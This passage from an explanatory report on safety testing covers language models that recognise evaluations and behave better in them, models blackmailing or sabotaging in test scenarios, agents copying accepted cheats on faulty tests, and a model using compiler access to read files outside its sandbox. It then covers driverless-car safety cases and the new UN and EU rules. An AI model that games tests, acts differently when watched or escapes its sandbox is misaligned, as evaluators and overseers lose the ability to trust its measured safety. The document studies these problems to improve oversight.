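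The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, and calculated that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked for mattered less, but they could matter more when a release adds new abilities, because old conversations contain no requests for things the old model couldn't do.

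Replay also needs data that outsiders don't have, so Williams and colleagues tried it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, and if they behave better when they recognize a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. A car, by contrast, doesn't drive differently on a test track unless someone programs it to.

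Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asking up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from an evaluation. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family.

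These scores depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between some models' scores. The choice of real transcripts mattered too, because all the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

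A second method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and count how often it mentions being tested. Williams and colleagues used both methods on GPT-5.2, and also counted reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee its work:

| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
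|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

These detection rates correspond to about 0.97 on the scale that Li and colleagues used, higher than any of their 12 models scored. The difference probably comes from the tests, many of which GPT-5.2 could identify from exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A recognition rate therefore depends on the tests as well as the model, so developers need to measure it again for each new set of tests.

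The two methods also gave very different results in the reward-hacking row. GPT-5.2 identified all of these tests when asked, but mentioned being tested in only 1.2% of its reasoning. It may not have considered whether it was being tested until asked, or it may have recognised the tests without writing so. To separate these possibilities, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with scores above 0.7. A probe can show that the network contains this information, but not that the network uses it.

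More recent models show no sign of losing the ability to recognize tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned this about as often as its predecessors, and that the model's internal activity also showed it recognizing tests without writing this down.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

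Suppose an agent recognises 90% of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1% of situations it takes to be real. Its measured failure rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% rate in real use. More runs would make the estimate of 0.1% more precise but would not move it closer to 1%.

Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test by suppressing the internal activity that signals a test and running the same scenarios again. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model then cooperated modestly more often with harmful instructions and misuse, while other results changed little. This is the most direct evidence available for a leading model, and it suggests that Anthropic's tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

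Evidence from smaller models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link in openly available models between detecting a test and acting differently in it. The purpose a model attributes to the test may matter more. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability rather than safety. A single recognition rate would combine these two cases, although they push the result in opposite directions.

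A model can also recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a harmless kind of label to their code more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from the main model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points remained. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. The experiment shows that a low rate of mentions is weak evidence that a test is sound, but not that the behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers trained it in.

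Some evaluators have already discarded results for this reason. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

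### More realistic scenarios

Developers can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how well this works for Petri. An AI judge was shown an audit transcript next to a real one and asked which was the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would mistake the audit for the real transcript half the time. It did so for 4.6% of ordinary Petri audits, and for 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tool definitions and code instead of inventing its own.

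Tools are the hardest part to imitate, because their results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. With no extra help, the simulated sessions passed as real 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to the network. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

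Safety tests most need realism in extreme situations, where it is hardest to achieve. Kissane and colleagues also tried a scenario in which the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with the real materials, this scenario almost never passed as real. Rewriting the story raised the rate to 15.0%, and combining the new story with the materials raised it to 19.3%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that whether a model recognizes a test depends on how plausible the task is rather than on how realistic the surroundings are. Real conversations about harmful subjects also looked like tests to the judge, so part of the problem is that extreme situations are rare and strange even when they are real.

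Testers therefore have to choose between realism and coverage of rare failures. Replayed conversations look almost exactly like real use, but even a million of them will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Invented scenarios can cover that failure, but models are likely to distinguish them from real use. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for rare, severe risks and replay for common problems.

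It is also unclear how much the extra realism changes the results. In Kissane and colleagues' audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated at about the same rate in realistic and unrealistic surroundings, which is mildly reassuring for earlier tests of cheating. But even the improved audits failed to pass as real two-thirds of the time, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it.

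### Training on cases like the test

A model can also do well on a test because it has trained on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with three invented scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 could serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average it did so in 22% of runs. They then trained copies of the model on different material:

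| Training material | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, with the model declining | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about the same as the row above |

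A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training looked quite different from the test.

The last two models had nearly the same score on the three scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found a difference when they ran a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. Anyone who judges such a score therefore needs to know what the developer trained on, just as a car's pass rate means little when the developer has tuned the car on the same scenarios.

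Released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on invented temptations of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such temptations. Opus 4.5 scored zero on these scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee safety in all possible situations.

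### From one agent to a team

Vaid's experiments show that an agent's results when tested alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a separate run of one of six commercial models. Most used an OpenAI model named gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of runs when working alone.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The network was the same in both cases, and every agent's instructions forbade cheating. In a later experiment with 78 agents per condition, one accepted cheat was enough to produce most of the effect:

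| Model | No accepted cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In the first round, 33% of agents in teams cheated even though the file was empty and there was nothing yet to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

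Catching the cheats didn't always prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. The agents may have taken the system's acceptance of a cheat as permission, or they may have learned a method that worked. Warnings from an honest teammate were more effective if they came early. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the file showed that it had.

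Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception throughout, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

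Agents' exposure to accepted cheats depends on their own behavior, which makes testing difficult. Suppose that agents have an accepted cheat in view on 10% of their tasks. On tasks with a faulty test, the rates of 7% and 94% then give an overall cheating rate of 15.7%, more than twice the 7% rate for agents working alone. But every new cheat that the system accepts exposes more agents, so the 10% share will grow. Testers have to run the whole team for several rounds to see where the cheating rate settles.

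The choice of test material also matters. In 48 of 84 runs, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A scenario that used only the experimenters' cheats would have greatly understated how often agents copy cheats.

### Which claims the tests can support

Agent tests can support the weakest of the four claims, that the system passed these scenarios. The record has to include the model version, the instructions, the tools, the judge and anything in memory. Because results vary between runs, the developer should report how often the agent passed each scenario rather than whether it passed.

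Developers can make claims about the failure rate in new situations only for a stated kind of use. If a developer replays 100,000 random conversations and finds no failures, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate. Allowing for a 21-fold error, like the one for calculator hacking, raises the bound to about 0.06%. Even this bound applies only if people use the new model as they used the old one, and only to the kinds of conversation replayed. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Handwritten scenarios and automated audits can't support such a claim, because nobody knows how often their situations occur.

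Testing cannot show that an agent never misbehaves within some region. An agent's behaviour can change by any amount between two sets of instructions, whereas the simple car's score changed steadily with the gap. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence made a large difference. Developers can instead limit what the agent can do. If the permission system works, an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever it reads. Such barriers also need testing. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, the model could send code to a compiler beyond its closed-off test environment, and in one of thousands of trials it used this access to read files it should not have been able to reach.

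To show that an agent is as safe as a competent, careful person, testers would have to put people in the same scenarios. Vaid's study had no human participants, so it can't show whether 7% is better or worse than a programmer would do. This would be one of the easier comparisons to run, because programmers could attempt the same problems with the same faulty tests and the same file of teammates' work. But it would cover only one kind of task, and a general claim would need a similar comparison for each of the many other tasks people give agents.

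## Approving a system and monitoring it in service

In the European Union and Japan, a manufacturer cannot sell a driverless car until an authority approves it. The authority cannot rerun millions of simulations, so it mostly judges the manufacturer's safety case, a document in which the manufacturer makes claims about the car, cites evidence such as test results, and argues that the evidence supports the claims. A careful manufacturer also records doubts about each claim, which safety engineers call defeaters.

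*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains why automated driving needs this structure. Older standards cover hardware and software failures and functions that fall short of their purpose, but are not enough for a self-driving car. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, adds a safety case with claims about the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes.

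### A safety case for the cut-in

Suppose a developer wants to show that the car can safely handle motorway cut-ins without a human driver. In simulation, it has passed 2,995 random cut-ins without touching the other vehicle. The developer needs six claims to get from this result to the road:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Do scenario tests support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car fails in at most 0.1% of simulated cut-ins | 2,995 passes | An earlier series may have failed | Yes |
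| 2. The simulated cut-ins match real ones in kind and frequency | A year of recorded traffic | Drivers may cut in closer once they know the car yields | No |
| 3. The "no contact" rule catches every failure that matters | Engineers' review | The rule passes a car that brakes so hard that a lorry behind swerves | No |
| 4. A car that passes in simulation also passes on the road | 60 track runs without a failure | None of the runs took place in heavy spray | Partly |
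| 5. The cars on sale match the tested car | Software and calibration records | Sensors drift with age | No |
| 6. One failure in 1,000 cut-ins is safe enough | Comparison with a careful driver | See below | No |

The evidence for claim 4 is much weaker than the evidence for claim 1. Sixty clean track runs show, with 95% confidence, only that at most 4.9% of simulated passes would fail in reality, which is nearly fifty times the 0.1% failure rate the developer wants to claim. To keep that figure, the developer would have to measure the simulator's errors and show that they are too small to change the verdicts.

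Claim 6 is false. At two cut-ins an hour, the car would have a collision about every 500 hours, or every 50,000 km at 100 km/h. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would have a collision roughly every three years from cut-ins alone, which is worse than any careful driver's record. The safety case therefore fails even though the car has passed every test. The developer might fix this by adding a verified fallback that prevents 99% of these collisions, leaving one every 5 million km. The developer would then need evidence that the fallback doesn't fail in the same conditions as the main system.

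Even with a stricter failure rate in claim 6, the doubts about the six claims would add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each claim, they can be only 70% sure that all six are true in the worst case, where the doubts don't overlap. Running ten times as many simulated cut-ins would remove most of the doubt about claim 1 but none of the doubt about the other five, which would raise the 70% to about 75%.

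### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle-standards forum approved the same rules for automated driving in two votes, because two treaties with different members govern vehicle standards. The rules cover cars that do all the driving within their operating domain, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over, but they exclude driver assistance.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
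|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU countries, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on members that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template for national rules, without mutual recognition |
| Start | End of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of members object | When a country adopts it into its own law |

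UN News expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month, but the secretary of the working party behind them expected January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The United Nations notice of 30 July confirms the later date for Regulation 185, because it gives members six months to object. A member can also accept the regulation but delay applying it.

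GTR 26 has no common starting date. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that a vote formally establishes such a regulation, and each country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it. In May, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. China's delegate told the working party that her country was basing a more detailed national regulation on the draft.

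#### What a manufacturer has to show

Under both texts, the manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for managing safety from development to the end of the car's life, and auditors check it. The manufacturer must then show that its virtual, track and road tests are credible. ISO/PAS 34506 offers a method for doing this for virtual tests. The safety case combines the results to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report serious events, and the cars must record safety-relevant data.

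The authority reads documents and audits the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. It can also require demonstrations or further tests, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

These confirmatory tests are too few to measure safety, since 30 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 9.5%. They are more useful for checking the manufacturer's evidence. If 10% of the passes reported from simulation would fail on a track, 30 randomly chosen repeats have a 96% chance of exposing at least one of these failures. If only 1% would fail, the chance is 26%.

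A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a technology whose failures are hard to list in advance, but it also gives authorities a great deal of discretion. An authority in one country could accept 60 track runs as support for claim 4 while an authority in another demanded 3,000, and under the 1958 Agreement the first country's approval would still count in the second.

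A guidance document is meant to make authorities' decisions more consistent. The version of 13 November 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers the structure of a safety case, approaches to test environments, and monitoring after release. An earlier draft from UNECE included reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, but added no obligations. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers will therefore probably be able to apply for approval about two months before the guidance is adopted.

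The benchmark of a competent and careful driver also needs more detail. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparing a car with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warned that in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become an "unreviewed" statement by the company about itself. It wants independent experts or the regulator to check the claims.

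#### End-to-end systems

Some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding what to do, an approach known as end-to-end driving. The new UN rules for automated vehicles have no special requirements for it. Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer who specialises in safe autonomy, calls the rules technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

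In October 2026, Japan proposed that the working group look more closely at end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the paper, Japan acknowledges that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but is concerned about how well people can see why the model made a decision, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of a crash. Japan wants the group to identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

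Technology-neutral rules suit tests of the whole car, because those tests don't depend on how the software works inside. The rules work less well for the rest of the safety case. Engineers can make separate claims about detection and braking in a conventional design and find out which one failed, as researchers did with the small car's depth sensor, but an end-to-end model may have no separate parts to check.

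### The European rules of 2022

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. It requires a safety management system, in-service reports and evidence from scenarios. It sorts the scenarios into nominal (ordinary traffic), critical (rare or difficult conditions, such as low sun that dazzles a camera) and failure (a component breaks).

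The European benchmark may be easier to meet than the UN's. The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manually driven vehicles include those with tired or distracted drivers, whereas the UN's competent and careful driver is presumably neither. If human drivers as a whole had an injury crash every 500,000 km, and careful ones every 1,000,000 km, a system that had one every 700,000 km would meet the European standard but not the UN's.

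Until this year, EU countries together could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each driverless type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this cap, starting with automated valet parking. Its requirements for parking are stricter than the UN rules for driving in general. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. To comply, the car must never fail in a region of scenarios, which limits its speed as well as its reactions. If a child could step out 3 metres ahead, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared must be going no faster than about 18 km/h to stop in time.

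The approval authority sets the pass criteria for parking and can add scenarios, which matters because the prescribed tests have a loophole. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. A system that can't detect a crawling toddler could therefore pass every prescribed test without facing an object that small. If the authority notices this, it can require a smaller object.

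### Safety performance indicators

Some claims in a safety case can become false after approval even if the car doesn't change. UL 4600 therefore uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each linked to a particular claim. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average delay per trip, has no such link. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a measurement that crosses its threshold indicates that the linked claim no longer holds. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes the purpose of these indicators as checking whether the assumptions behind a safety case still hold.

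A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Suppose a fleet has 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo's did in its early driverless service. At that rate, it would have about 10 over 24 million miles. If the developer sets the threshold at 16 over that distance, a fleet whose crash rate hasn't changed will reach it about 5% of the time, and one whose rate has doubled will reach it 84% of the time. But after 24 million miles, the fleet with the doubled rate will have had about 20 injury crashes, 10 more than at the original rate.

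Leading indicators measure warning signs and can change much sooner. For claim 2, the developer could track the share of cut-ins that leave a gap of 5 to 10 metres. If the safety case assumes 2%, a fleet with 100,000 cut-ins a day should record about 2,000 of these a day, and chance would typically shift that count by only about 44. Weather and holidays will shift it more, so the developer might set the threshold at 2.5% averaged over a week. If drivers learn that the car always yields and the share doubles to 4%, the weekly average will cross the threshold within days, quite possibly before anyone is hurt.

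#### When an indicator crosses its threshold

When an indicator is breached, the developer should reopen the safety case at the claim the breach contradicts and work out which other claims depend on it. If close cut-ins double to 4% but the car fails in at most 0.41% of them, the increase adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall bound. The developer can correct the figure and leave the cars on the road. If the indicator instead shows that the radar detects vehicles half a second late in heavy spray, every simulated test the car passed at a short gap in wet weather is in doubt. The developer should then keep the cars off the road in heavy spray until engineers have corrected the simulator and repeated the tests.

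Before release, developers should set the thresholds and decide how they will respond if one is breached. Otherwise, a company under commercial pressure can deal with a breach by raising the threshold.

Indicators from the company's own data can also miss failures, such as the school-bus violations that the Austin school district recorded. The EU regulation allows for this by defining in-service monitoring to include data from sources other than the manufacturer. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven along with crashes, since a crash rate can't be calculated without the distance. It also wants reports to state whether the car had left its operating domain and whether remote staff were helping it.

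Crash reports leave out events like the San Francisco power cut, but two proposals from autumn 2026 are relevant to them. Britain suggested considering requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet.

#### The Commission's crash and near-crash results

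A leading indicator is useful only if it is related to actual harm. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of this relationship, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The test used SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It compared how well distance-based and time-based measures distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

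Both measures clearly help distinguish crashes from normal driving, but neither is accurate enough to act on in a single case. A measure with a score of 0.883 might, at one setting, flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the measure would raise about 20,000 false alarms for each crash. It would work better as an average over a fleet, where a steady rise in the share of flagged driving could be an early warning.

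The results don't yet show that such a warning would be right. They distinguish crashes from normal driving, but a regulator needs to know whether a fleet with more close calls goes on to have more crashes. They also come from human drivers, and a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds can safely follow more closely than a person, so the same distance may be less risky for the car. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other datasets and to data from the field, which could help with both problems.

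### Is release justified, or is it an experiment?

Regulators who support the new rules accept that no test before release can settle every question. They think an audited process, a reviewed safety case and continuous monitoring justify putting the cars on the road. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the rules, told AFP that the rules were "not a compromise on safety". The international motoring federation, FIA, was more cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

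Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) that approval under the 2022 European regulation never resolves the uncertainty about how a car will behave. He builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are hard to scrutinise, and adds that some of a car's behaviour arises only from its interactions with an open, physical environment. By his account, regulators have responded by limiting where the cars may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system instead of its components, and moving much of the testing to public roads and the period after sale. He concludes that regulators and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release, and that the public become subjects of a continuing experiment.

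Defenders of staged release could accept much of this and still argue for keeping the experiment small. The EU's cap of 1,500 registrations limits how many people are exposed to a dangerous design. By September 2026, 22 countries had signed a declaration supporting cross-border test areas for what The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026) calls commercial pre-deployment.

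#### The evidence for each position

Eriksson is right that approval leaves uncertainty. No company will drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles on a test track. The failures with school buses and dark traffic signals were also discovered in service. But they happened in the United States, so they are better evidence about testing in general than about European approval.

Even if release is an experiment, it isn't necessarily wrong, because keeping human drivers also puts the public at risk. Waymo's record suggests that the people around its cars have been safer on average than they would have been around human drivers, but it isn't evidence that another company's cars are safe. Eriksson's comparison does highlight that an acceptable experiment needs a rule for when to stop and results that outsiders can see.

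A recent Dutch case shows that outsiders may not see the grounds for an approval. The vehicle regulator RDW approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" in April 2026. This is a driver-assistance system, which requires constant human attention, so the new UN rules don't apply to it. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW declined to publish why it judged the system safe or how it had evaluated it. RDW told Reuters that doing so would reveal commercial secrets, and emails showed that Tesla had pressed it for confidentiality since late 2024. RDW said it had tested the system extensively on tracks and public roads and had not relied on Tesla's statistics. Its work may well have been good, but outsiders can't check it. EU countries may vote on the system on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a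 road safety organisation. ETSC has argued that Europe's monitoring and transparency lag behind the technology, most directly in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece by its director, Avenoso (2026).

The regulators' position has the least direct evidence so far. Regulation 185 isn't in force, so no fleet approved under it has a safety record. Auditing a company's procedures will probably help, because somebody has to notice an indicator and act on it, but good procedures don't guarantee a safe car. Comparing predicted crash rates with actual ones could provide evidence.

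The main argument for staging is that a small first fleet can expose a very dangerous design before it kills many people. Suppose a design kills people ten times as often as human drivers do, and the cars drive around the clock at 25 miles per hour. With 1,500 cars on the road, about three people would die in the first month, with a 95% chance of at least one death to alert the regulator. With 100,000 cars, about 200 people would die in the same month. Staging helps less when a design is only slightly worse than a human driver, because detecting the difference with 1,500 cars would take years. It also reveals little about places where the first cars don't drive, which is a good reason to run trials in several countries.

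All three positions depend on effective monitoring. A small first stage gives little protection if nobody looks at the results before the second stage begins, and an audited process can't correct a fault that the company never detects.

### Questions for an assessor

Anyone who has to judge a scenario-test report, whether for a car or another system, can start with these questions:

- **What does the report claim?** It could concern only these runs, a failure rate, a whole region or a comparison with a human. The evidence for one doesn't support another.
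- **How did the developer choose the scenarios?** For a failure rate, ask where the probabilities came from and how old the data are.
- **What share of real situations does the set leave out?** "100% coverage" of five parameters gives no answer.
- **How many series came before this one?** Ask whether the developer restarted the count after a failure.
- **Which bad runs would the rule pass?** Look at the runs that passed by the smallest margin, and at every collision that a reference driver excused as unavoidable.
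- **How many simulated passes did someone repeat in reality?** Ask who picked them, how many failed, and which conditions nobody tried.
- **Did the developer train or tune the system on these scenarios?** If so, ask for results on scenarios drawn after the version was final.
- **Is the tested version the one in use?** For a system that learns, ask what limits how far it can change and who tested those limits.
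- **Could the system tell that it was in a test?** This matters most for language models.
- **How often would a system with this failure rate harm someone?** Convert the rate into failures per year for the whole fleet before deciding whether it is acceptable.
- **Which result would make the developer withdraw the claim?** The report should name the indicator, the threshold and the person who has to act.
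- **Who outside the company has seen the raw results?** If nobody has, the assessor should ask to rerun a random sample of the passes.
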